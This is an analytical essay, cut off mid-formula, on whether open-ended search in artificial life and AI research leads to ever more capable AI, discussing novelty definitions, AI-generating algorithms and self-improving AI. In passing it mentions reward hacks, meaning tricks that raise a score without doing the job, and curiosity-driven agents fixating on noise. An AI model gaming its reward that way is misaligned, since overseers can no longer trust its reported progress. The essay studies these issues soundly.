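# Why unbounded novelty does not imply unbounded capability

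## What do novelty, capability and open-ended search mean?

Open-ended search is a process that keeps generating new designs, behaviours or problems with no fixed final goal. Biological evolution is the usual example, and since the early 1990s researchers have tried to build software with the same property. People hope such software will produce both novelty, meaning output that differs from what came before, and capability, meaning better performance on some set of tasks. The two are easy to confuse. A program that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 can print new numbers forever without getting better at any task.

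### Novelty needs a yardstick

Whether something is new depends on what is compared. Every snowflake is new to an observer who records the position of each molecule, but hardly any are new to one who only counts the arms. Novelty therefore means difference from what a system has produced before, as judged by a stated measure or observer.

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) based a classification of novelty on this dependence in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. They argue that an observer always describes a system through a model, which lists the kinds of things in the system and the values their properties can take. The observer writes models using the concepts in a meta-model, which relates to the model roughly as a map's key relates to the map. New things fall into three levels, according to how much of the description the observer has to rewrite.

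Variation leaves the model unchanged, as when a variable x goes from 4 to 5, a finch's beak gets longer, or a shop changes its prices. Innovation changes the model but keeps its concepts. For example, x takes the value 0.5 where the model allowed only whole numbers, or a new species enters an ecosystem. Transformation changes the meta-model. When single cells first join into a multicellular organism, a model with no concept above the cell can't describe the result, so the observer has to add a level. (Banzhaf and colleagues first called this emergence. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the later name, transformation.) Adding a given level counts as a transformation only the first time, so the next new kind of multicellular organism is an innovation.

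Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it can go on producing innovations or transformations. Variation does not qualify because any moving system shows it. A car on the road, for example, constantly changes state without changing the number or kind of its parts. The counting program also shows only variation if the observer's model is "x is a whole number". But if the model is "x is a whole number below 1,000", the thousandth step takes x out of range. The paper gives a value outside the modelled range as an example of innovation, so this step counts as one, even though the program did the same thing in the previous 999 steps. The scheme openly makes the level of novelty relative to a model, so a claim of endless innovation means little until the claimant names the model and defends the choice.

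Definitions of novelty also differ in which version of the model they use. Banzhaf and colleagues (2016) compare each new thing with the observer's current model. Tim Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), compares it with the model that applied when the system started. He also renames variation "exploratory" novelty and, unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, counts its continued production as one form of open-endedness.

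A software simulation involves two models: the programmer's, which is written into the code, and the one observers use to describe what they see. Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, use the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The code contains only cells, but people who watch it run soon start talking about gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. Their model has changed, while the programmer's has not. On this view, such simulations show innovation and emergence but probably cannot keep producing them, because the fixed code has no way to use a glider as a new building block.

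Artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware and chemistry, has an example similar to the counting program. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple system by Hintze that keeps generating new entities which are statistically much the same as one another. The paper calls this diversity trivial and concludes that the field needs a criterion for which new things are interesting. One candidate comes from a study of patent records, which counted a new cluster of inventions as interesting if it stood out enough for a learning algorithm running alongside the data to detect it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a system by how long it stays in repeating patterns and how many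 such patterns it passes through. A system that settles into a single pattern scores zero, and so does one that never repeats a state, such as the counting program.

### Capability needs tasks

Capability is how well a system performs on a stated set of tasks, including tasks it has not encountered before. Unfamiliar tasks matter because they can distinguish systems that perform equally well on familiar ones. For example, a table of the products of all whole numbers up to 100 and a program that multiplies will score the same on questions from the table, but only the program will get 101 times 102 right. Transfer is when improvement on one task carries over to a different task.

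The tasks need to be stated because whether something counts as an improvement depends on them. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of bicycle gears, which look like an advance only in a world with hills and to people who want to climb them.

"Unbounded capability" can mean at least three things. One is that s(t), the best score reached by time t, eventually passes any given target. A score can improve forever without doing this. For example, a classifier's accuracy could rise from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and so on, but it can never pass 100%. The distance a simulated robot can jump has no maximum built into the scale, though the physics of the simulation may impose one.

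Unbounded capability can also mean a growing number of mastered tasks. Each task may have a maximum score, or be simply pass or fail, as long as N(t), the number of tasks on which the system reaches a given score, keeps growing. N(t) can grow forever only if the set of tasks is infinite or keeps expanding, which makes this form of unbounded capability the easiest to fake. If "print 7" and "print 8" count as separate tasks, the counting program gains a capability with every number it prints, but only because of how the tasks were counted. The count is informative only when the rule for telling tasks apart is independent of the system under test. The opposite error is to mistake an infinite number of mastered tasks for improvement. A program that can add any two whole numbers can do infinitely many sums from the start, yet it never gets better.

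The remaining meaning is that each task takes less time, money or energy. This amount, c(t), cannot go below zero, so "unbounded" has to mean that it gets arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed supply B is then enough for B/c(t) tasks, a number that rises without limit. If c(t) has a floor above zero, the number of tasks can grow only by a finite multiple. This kind of capability can rise without any new output. For example, a chess program on a faster computer can play exactly the same moves in half the time. The counting program is the opposite case, since it produces novelty without gaining capability.

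No experiment can run for ever, so none can prove that a quantity is unbounded. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues accept this in *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, and suggest weaker evidence. Researchers can fit curves to the data and check whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling. Or they can raise physical limits, such as memory or population size, and see whether the ceiling rises with them.

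### Diversity and complexity are different again

Researchers often measure diversity or complexity when their question is about novelty or capability. Diversity is the number, or spread, of different kinds of thing present at one time, whereas a thing is novel if it differs from what came before. A seed bank has great diversity but generates nothing new. Conversely, a population of ten types in which a never-before-seen type replaces an old one each generation produces novelty forever, while its diversity stays at ten.

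In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) measured diversity separately from "evolutionary activity". Their two measures of activity track how long a system's components persist, reasoning that a component that lasts has probably been useful. They then classified evolving systems by whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded.

Complexity is harder to define, and the field has no agreed measure of it. Loosely, it is the number of parts a thing has and how intricately they depend on one another. Banzhaf and colleagues complain that many papers leave the difference between novelty and complexity unclear. In one of their biological examples, bacteria that live inside a larger organism can lose much of their own structure, so a new arrangement at one level comes with simplification at another. Whether complexity grows also depends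 on what one measures. The counting program's numerals get longer and longer, while the program itself stays a line or two of code. Complexity is also different from capability, since a machine with more interlocking parts may do the same job worse.

At the York workshop, Emily Dolson explained that a system must change to produce novelty, and must produce novelty to increase in complexity or meaningful diversity. Growing complexity is therefore evidence of novelty, but not the reverse. At the same meeting, Alastair Channon objected to including complexity in the definition of open-ended evolution, because researchers could then no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity. The same objection applies to capability, since a definition of open-endedness that included improvement would assume an answer to whether novelty brings improvement. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity,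 and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) lists the relation between novelty, functional complexity and adaptation as an open question.

### The evolutionary loop, with and without a goal

Much of the software for open-ended search descends from the evolutionary algorithm, which is loosely modeled on natural selection. One example is genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. As Abramsky and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with a population of programs. It varies them by changing code at random (mutation) and by splicing together pieces of different programs (recombination). It then scores each new program on how well it does the user's task, and this score is called the program's fitness. It keeps the better programs, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition.

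Selection means keeping some candidates and discarding others according to a test of quality. The verifier is whatever carries out the test, such as a benchmark, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a human judge. Retention means storing what the search has found so that later rounds can build on it.

Removing the fixed goal changes only the test in the search loop. Stanley and colleagues use the example of wings to explain why one might remove it. If the goal is to walk as fast as possible and the search finds a precursor to wings, the algorithm discards it because it doesn't increase walking speed. Everything that might have developed from the precursor is lost too. Such a find is usually called a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a better one reachable without itself looking like progress.

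A search without a goal usually still has some test that candidates must pass, and the test can take several forms. Novelty search rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. It stores earlier candidates in an archive and compares behaviours by a set of features called the behaviour space. Other systems set a minimal criterion and let any candidate that meets it reproduce. In Tierra, an early simulated world of self-copying programs, the programmer supplied no explicit score, and the programs that managed to copy themselves persisted.

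A search without a goal loses both a natural place to stop and a running record of progress. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that "end" can mean either a halt or an aim, and that a process may lack one without lacking the other. A roll of the dice has no aim but soon halts, while a system stuck in a repeating cycle runs indefinitely even though it has already reached its final state. They take open-endedness to require the absence of both. The record of progress is lost because it depends on the goal. In a conventional evolutionary algorithm, the fitness curve also measures capability, at least on the one task that defines fitness. Without a goal, someone has to bring in tasks from outside to find out whether the search is making progress.

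### From artificial life to AI

The phrase "open-ended evolution" comes from artificial life. Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, used it in a paper that aimed to generate increasing diversity and complexity in a computer, modelled on the Cambrian explosion (Ray, 1991). *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier account that finds the phrase in work by Lindgren from 1991 and in later work by Ray, from 1996.

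Researchers disagreed early on about what the phrase required. Mark Bedau's 1998 definition required a continuing supply of "significantly new kinds of adaptive responses" to new kinds of challenge. An adaptive trait helps its bearer survive or reproduce, so Bedau's definition included a test of quality. A year later, Tim Taylor required only that a system's components keep evolving new forms, and added that this need not imply progress. Banzhaf and colleagues call the novelty-only reading the most classical one. The adaptive reading looks at least as old, since the first activity statistics date from 1992 and, according to the York report, were meant to detect new adaptations. In 2015, Channon still described widespread agreement on the continued evolution of new adaptive traits.

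He also showed that a system can meet that demand easily. If strings of bits evolve in an environment that favours longer strings, each extra bit is a new adaptive trait. String length is also a score with no maximum, but on a task of no interest to anyone. Channon therefore also wanted a sustained rise in accumulated adaptive success. Biologists who study innovation make a similar distinction. Packard and colleagues cite a definition by Hochberg and others under which a novelty counts as an innovation only if it is a qualitative change in a trait and has positive fitness. This is stricter than Banzhaf's use of the word, which allows an innovation to be useless.

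The early systems disappointed. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and its successor Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out. Channon's simulated world, Geb, passed the activity test for unbounded evolution, but Stanley and colleagues judged that anyone watching such worlds could see that they fell far short of nature.

Meanwhile, interest in open-endedness spread beyond evolution. In 2008 Lehman and co-workers linked it to ambitious problems in machine learning. In 2017 Stanley and colleagues presented it as a possible path to general AI, arguing that open-ended evolution had already produced human intelligence. By 2019 Packard and colleagues were discussing open-endedness in any form, because a process of continuing invention need not be biological, or even Darwinian. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues gave a formal definition that refers to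 an observer, and called open-endedness essential for any artificial superhuman intelligence.

The requirement that novelty be adaptive did not automatically carry over from simulated ecologies to other systems. In a simulated ecology, survival tests what is new whether or not anyone's definition mentions it. A program that generates images or research ideas has no such test until somebody adds one. Researchers can still leave it out and call the system open-ended, because they don't fully agree on what the term means. López-Díaz and colleagues found in 2025 that some require complexity that can grow without limit, while others require only that a system keep producing things nobody has seen before.

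## Why do some researchers expect open-ended search to produce ever more capable AI?

The case for open-ended search can be read as an answer to an older argument that even human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made that argument in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity", a radical break in history, by that year. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their reasoning. Faster computers would not be enough without the right software, which could come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought scientific understanding of the brain would come far too slowly.

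They called the reason the "complexity brake". In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it. The brain is especially hard because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

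Allen and Greaves were writing about human scientists who study brains, but the worry extends to AI that improves itself. If a system has to understand its own workings before it can improve them, each improvement may make those workings harder to understand. Suppose that a system at level k works k times as fast as one at level 1, but that the next step up takes k² units of work. Each step then takes k units of time, so the system reaches level 10 after 45 units and level 100 only after 4,950. It keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If the work grew only in proportion to k, every step would take the same time. Progress therefore slows only if the difficulty of the next step grows faster than the system's ability to take it.

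One reply is that understanding isn't needed. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, points out that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand. But a faithful copy of a brain is only as good as the original. Evolution supports a stronger reply, because it improved brains even though nothing in the process understood them. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes evolution as a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" that nonetheless got from the simplest self-copying molecules to the human mind. He expects software modelled on evolution to produce machines that people don't understand either, and would have to take apart afterwards to learn how intelligence works. Stanley and colleagues add a reason to think this is practical. A brain has trillions of connections, but the process that produced it may be much simpler to describe and therefore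 to program.

Evolution does refute the idea that improvement always requires understanding, but only because of selection. Animals with useful changes to their brains left more offspring, so nothing had to know why those changes were useful. A search can also propose changes blindly and still succeed if some process identifies which ones helped. Without such a process, the example of evolution doesn't answer Allen and Greaves.

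### The advocates' case

In 2017, Stanley and colleagues described natural evolution as "like a single run of a single algorithm" that had invented all of nature, with human intelligence only one of its many products. Nobody had programmed anything comparable, and even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon stopped finding anything new. But the ingredients, such as interaction, selection and reproduction, did not seem specific to biology. They therefore thought a general algorithm for endless invention should be possible, and that it might be "a path to AI, or the path to AI".

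Clune turned the suggestion into a research programme. In his account, most AI researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence by hand, and somebody will eventually have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn three things automatically: the structure of the neural network, how it learns, and the environments it trains in. He is motivated partly by the history of machine learning, in which systems that learn their own features for recognizing images have, since about 2012, overtaken systems that use features programmers specified by hand. He also cites evolution, which he calls an "existence proof" that an algorithm can generate general intelligence.

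Open-ended search would supply the training environments. Clune expects that rewarding progress towards an ambitious target, such as a high score on an intelligence test, would fail. Following Stanley and Lehman, he gives the example of breeding bacteria for their IQ. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores couldn't guide the search. In other cases, rewarding higher scores may lead the search away from the target. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to it. Clune has more hope for an algorithm that endlessly invents challenging environments and finds agents that can solve them. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments.

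*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues for combining open-ended search with foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots. Open-ended search had long had trouble finding things that were both new and interesting to people. Foundation models have learned something about what people find interesting from a great deal of human writing, so they can both suggest variations and choose which to pursue. The paper also argues that open-ended search can help foundation models. Hughes and colleagues doubt that training on a fixed collection of human data will be enough for superhuman intelligence, and think a model will need to generate its own knowledge and test it against evidence.

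Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the 2024 paper, are among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a company based on this idea. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, as Brandom (2026) reported in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* The company writes on its home page that Darwinian and cultural evolution both build up an archive of "interestingly different discoveries" in which each innovation builds on earlier ones, and that both "have no ceiling and keep innovating forever". It concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to begin with AI research and then move on to the other sciences. The Japanese company Sakana AI makes the same comparison to evolution in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, where it writes that evolution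 "innovates endlessly by building upon past discoveries".

### The argument in steps

Put together, these texts suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it.
2. Evolution could do this because it is open-ended.
3. Programmers can give software the same property at a cost they can afford.
4. Open-ended software will innovate without end, and each innovation will build on earlier ones.
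5. Software that innovates without end becomes ever more capable.
6. Therefore, open-ended software will lead to superintelligence.

Evolution produced human intelligence, so we know this can happen. But a single case is little evidence of how likely it is, particularly since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did happen. Clune himself treats the likelihood of intelligence emerging, even under suitable conditions, as an open question that AI-generating algorithms might one day help settle.

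It is harder to show that open-endedness was responsible, because evolution also had fierce competition, billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Advocates of open-ended search differ over how much the standard account of evolution helps. Clune thinks rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce what happened on Earth, because nature also rewards performance within each way of life, as when faster cheetahs replace slower ones. He accepts, though, that nobody knows all the ingredients that mattered. Stanley and colleagues find the standard account of selection, fitness and competition illuminating as analysis but "a poor fit for synthesis", meaning that it doesn't tell a programmer how to write an open-ended algorithm.

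It is uncertain whether software can do the same with a practical amount of computation. Clune describes the computation that evolution used as "unfathomable", but predicts that a better understanding of what environments contribute will reduce the amount needed by orders of magnitude. The systems built so far have levelled off. The novelty of AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, began to plateau after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's network. They expect POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses along with the simulated robots that cross them, to stop producing anything new once its robots can handle every terrain it can represent.

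Recursive states as fact that evolution has no ceiling, but a finite history can't establish that. The fact that innovations build on one another also doesn't imply that they lead toward any particular result. Clune mentions an algorithm that generates endless musical innovations as an example of an open-ended system that would never produce general AI. Each new piece could borrow from all the earlier ones without bringing the program any closer to doing anything except write music.

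### From "new" to "better"

Endless innovation seems to imply growing capability largely because "innovation" usually means something both new and useful. Banzhaf and colleagues use the word for anything new in kind, whether or not it is useful.

The argument that endless innovation brings endless improvement works only if "innovation" changes meaning partway through. If it means "something new", open-ended software innovates without end by definition, but it need not become more capable, because the search could keep filling its archive with different ways to fail. Clune points out that an almost infinite number of settings for a robot's neural network will make the robot fall over immediately. If "innovation" means "something better", endless innovation does imply endless improvement, at least by whatever standard "better" refers to. But then the claim that open-ended software will innovate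 without end can't be assumed, because that is what the argument was supposed to show.

Recursive's launch text shifts from novelty to growing ability. It first describes "interestingly different discoveries", which are novelties with some filter for interest. The examples that follow are all growing abilities: bodies, sight, simple reflexes, reasoning, language and science. A list of evolution's novelties would also have to include the bacteria that moved into larger organisms and lost much of their own structure. The text then returns to innovation that continues "forever", and ends with AI that "improves itself". After reading the series from reflexes to science, a reader will naturally take endless innovation to mean more steps of the same kind.

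Clune's 2019 version is stronger because he asks for new environments together with agents that solve them. Each environment has its own measure of success, so the search tests for quality as well as novelty. His argument has a different gap, because the endless series of environments may never include one that requires general intelligence, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 7. Clune recognizes part of this problem, noting that a program that can describe only obstacle courses will never produce a swimming world or a game of chess. He therefore proposes a way of describing environments that can express any possible one, which he calls "Darwin Complete". But being able to express an environment does not mean that the search will reach it, and Clune warns that such an expressive system might make the search intractable.

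Self-improvement requires a further step. These researchers describe evolution as a simple algorithm outside the minds it produced, whereas Recursive wants the products of the search to take over the search. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for one thing, but an algorithm could generate a capable AI that could not help improve the algorithm.

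### Superhuman AI may have to be open-ended, but the reverse does not follow

The title of Hughes and colleagues' paper is easy to misread as a promise that open-endedness will deliver superhuman AI. Their claim is that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and it depends on a definition. An observer watches a system turn out a sequence of "artifacts", which could be designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system counts as open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

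- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

The definition excludes some trivial cases. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of static. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

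Under this definition, the observer's predictions improve, but neither condition concerns how well the system, or anything it makes, performs a task. In one of the paper's examples, a person who reads a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of increasing complexity may find the sequence open-ended until their memory fills up. The reader learns a great deal even though the articles never change.

Hughes and colleagues define a superhuman AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such an AI must be capable of open-ended invention, because that is how people accumulate knowledge and technology. This is plausible if the tasks include invention, though "a wide range of tasks" does not strictly require that. They also say that a system is no longer open-ended for human observers if its products become too complex for people to understand, because people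 can't learn from them. Such a system could still be more capable than ever. The claim that a superhuman AI must be open-ended is therefore most secure for an observer who can understand what the system produces.

Even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, an open-ended system won't necessarily become superhuman. Hughes and colleagues recognise this. They classify AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended, but add that playing Go against itself will never lead it to new science or technology. They also write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage", meaning that an open-ended system can leave parts of its problem unexplored. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for human amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind.

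Hughes and colleagues' most important concession is that an open-ended system working in a broad domain, such as all of mathematics, all proteins or everything that can happen on a computer, may "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins. Such theorems could be true, surprising and instructive to anyone who read them in order, and so meet both conditions of the definition, without helping anyone solve a problem they cared about. Hughes and colleagues want ways to steer these systems towards useful results, but they describe doing so effectively while keeping the systems open-ended as an unsolved problem.

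### The filters in the proposals

Few of the advocates propose rewarding only novelty. Clune favours algorithms that look for the best-performing example of each kind of solution, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. Hughes and colleagues write that a self-improving model needs a scalable way to evaluate its own performance, and they base their approach on the scientific method, in which experiments eliminate wrong hypotheses. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company's system checks for random variation and "reward hacks" (tricks that raise a score without doing the job) before counting a result as progress.

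A model that filters for what people would find interesting can steer a search away from random noise, but what interests people isn't always useful. A chess puzzle can fascinate people without making anyone better at medicine. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Rocktäschel draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. If that is the problem, a machine that only adds interesting discoveries could make it worse.

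Clune's suggested filter for environments comes closer to a test of capability. It would keep a new environment if agents trained in earlier ones learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition rewards transfer, and the second screens out tasks that are too easy or too hard. But both compare generated environments only with one another. If those environments shared a set of made-up physical laws, agents could keep getting better at working under those laws without learning anything useful outside them. Clune describes how to tie the generator to problems people have as a "major open question."

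### What a sound version would need

With a filter included, the argument no longer has to treat "new" as if it meant "better". Open-ended search supplies candidates, including stepping stones, that a search with a fixed goal would have thrown away. A verifier picks out the ones that perform better, and an archive retains them for later work. Nobody has to understand why a candidate works, so the complexity brake doesn't apply in its original form. This version could be true, and the precedent of evolution fits it better than it fits a search for novelty alone. To reach ever more capable AI, however, it needs several more premises:

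1. The test measures performance on tasks that matter, and goes on doing so as candidates become more capable and better at exploiting its flaws. Recursive chose its first benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics and evaluators that it can harden against reward hacks. Many tasks have neither.
2. The search goes on finding candidates that pass, at a cost somebody can pay. The improvements also have to be large enough that they don't shrink towards a ceiling.
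3. What the archive retains makes further improvements easier to reach. A store of unrelated successes would not do this.
4. Gains on the tested tasks transfer to tasks outside the test. Without this premise the search may produce a superb specialist, as AlphaGo was.
5. For self-improving AI, the gains also have to make the search itself better, and do so fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Recursive predicts that the advantage of its automated research system "will compound". That is a prediction about the race between speed and difficulty that makes the complexity brake bite or fail. Replacing understanding with trial and error changes where the difficulty comes from, since the work now lies in finding and testing candidates, but it doesn't settle which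 side grows faster.

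## Can a system produce new things forever without getting better?

A system can produce new things forever without getting better. One example is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time a coin lands heads, and goes down by 1 each time it lands tails. The counter's position is harder to predict further into the future, but anyone who keeps watching can predict a given future position better as it approaches. Hughes and colleagues require these two properties of an open-ended system, and the counter has both without getting better at anything.

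### A random walk meets the definition

In the definition, ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. This error must keep rising for artifacts further ahead (novelty) and fall as t approaches T (learnability).

Television static fails the novelty condition because the thousandth frame ahead is no harder to predict than the next one. Its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, which means it comes from chance and no amount of data can remove it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced with data.

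The counter's movements, which mathematicians call a random walk, are also pure chance, but here the chance accumulates. Let X(t) be the position after t tosses. Heads and tails balance on average, so the best prediction of X(T) is simply the current position, X(t). Each of the remaining T − t tosses adds 1 to the expected squared error. The tosses are independent, so these contributions add up:

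ℓ(t, T) = E[(X(T) − X(t))²] = T − t

After 100 tosses, the expected squared error is 50 for position 150 and 100 for position 200. After 140 tosses, the error for position 150 falls to 10. The error always grows with T and shrinks as t advances, so the walk meets both conditions.

The walk meets the learnability condition even though the observer learns no rule. The observer knew from the start how the coin behaves, and position 150 becomes easier to predict only because fewer tosses remain. The result also holds if the observer measures surprise in bits instead of squared error. The expected surprise is then 1 bit for one toss ahead, 1.5 bits for two and about 1.8 bits for three, and it keeps rising. Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it stays open-ended on every timescale. The walk meets this definition, unlike AdA, whose novelty levelled off after about a month.

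Hughes and colleagues' paper suggests a reply, although their appendix on the subtleties of the definition does not discuss random walks. They let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the error measure. A research student reading a stack of papers, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. An observer of the counter could likewise decide that its position is dull and try to predict only the individual tosses. The error would then be the same for every future toss, so the walk would no longer count as novel. But observers have to fix the measure before they know anything about the system, because otherwise they could ignore what it produces and judge something they made up. The definition therefore excludes a dull system only if the observer happens to have chosen a measure that ignores what is dull about it.

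Even a well-chosen measure does not solve the problem. Suppose the observer tracks a chess program's rating, which each day either stays the same or drops two points, with equal probability. The best prediction for day T is today's rating minus one point for each day in between, and the expected squared error is again T − t. The ratings measure real capability and meet both conditions, yet the program gets steadily worse. This is possible because both conditions concern the size of the prediction errors, not the direction of change.

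A system can also improve without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play in Go and tries to predict how often each version of AlphaZero will beat it. The oracle finds none of them novel, although each may play better than the last. Hughes and colleagues also classify the foundation models of their day as not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data, no matter how many tasks they can do.

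### Growing complexity does not exclude trivial systems either

One could instead require a system to produce things of ever greater complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) formally requires that for every time t there be a later time at which the system is more complex. The paper points out that a trivial program that prints every string of symbols in order passes this test. It passes, for example, when complexity means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and they can produce only finitely many strings. A program that prints every string must therefore eventually print one that needs a longer program, and it will do so again and again without itself changing.

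Something similar can happen in an evolving population. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor examines a simple evolving system that Hintze claimed meets all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. Its agents walk across a grid, following genomes of left, right and forward instructions, and score more for crossing squares that few others cross. The genomes' complexity, measured by their compressed size, rose exponentially, and separate runs increasingly diverged, but Hintze found the agents' behaviour underwhelming. Taylor attributes this partly to the fact that each gene codes directly for one move, in a world with no physics from which a new kind of action could arise, so evolution could produce only more elaborate walks. He argues that continuing innovation and a given level of complexity are separate goals, and that researchers can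 reasonably pursue either.

### Agents that cannot stop watching television

The television matters in practice because some AI agents seek novelty. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When rewards are rare, researchers often add a curiosity bonus, such as extra reward for every observation the agent fails to predict. As *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains, such a bonus can reward the agent for observations that are unpredictable only because they are random, so the agent pursues noise instead of things it could learn.

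Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the reward. With the bonus, it usually learned to reach the reward every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

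Curiosity had done much better in video games. One type of curious agent, which never received the score as a reward, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games tested. Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be because designers lay out games so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. If so, seeking novelty led to higher scores because people had designed the games that way.

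An agent that ignores random noise could still get stuck on endless novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity reward that would keep an agent from being distracted by a television flipping at random between a few preset images. But the agent could still watch forever if the television stepped through an infinite series of new images.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a related result for agents that maximize such rewards perfectly. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. If the agent plays with the display instead, it responds to button presses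 with digits and colours according to a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

An agent that maximizes surprise always chooses to play, provided it values later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. So does an agent rewarded for its influence over what it will observe, and so does one rewarded for rarely seen observations if the run lasts at least 64 steps. The playing agent sees a varied display forever but misses the only fact it could have learned. The inspecting agent loses nothing, because it can simulate the display with dice. The playing agent cannot recover the fact it missed, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later.

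Rewarding the agent for what it learns about the world works better. In the alarm example, all four rewards of this kind that Viteri and colleagues tested favour inspection, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But in another example, two of the four give more reward for learning three unknown facts one at a time than for learning four at once, because several small changes of belief earn more in total than one large one. An agent that learns a great deal may also learn nothing it can use. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) describes an action that provides information of little use for the agent's task, and proposes a measure of exploration that takes the rewards into account.

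### How much must an agent know to do better?

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise the same objection to Hughes and colleagues' definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They write that an agent with endlessly novel and learnable behaviour "does not necessarily acquire information that enables improved performance". They therefore propose measuring how much an agent has to know to perform as well as it does.

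They work with bandit problems, named after slot machines. On each turn, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward. The average reward for an action depends on facts about the environment, written θ, which the agent doesn't know at the start. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that would allow someone to earn ρ on average:

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average

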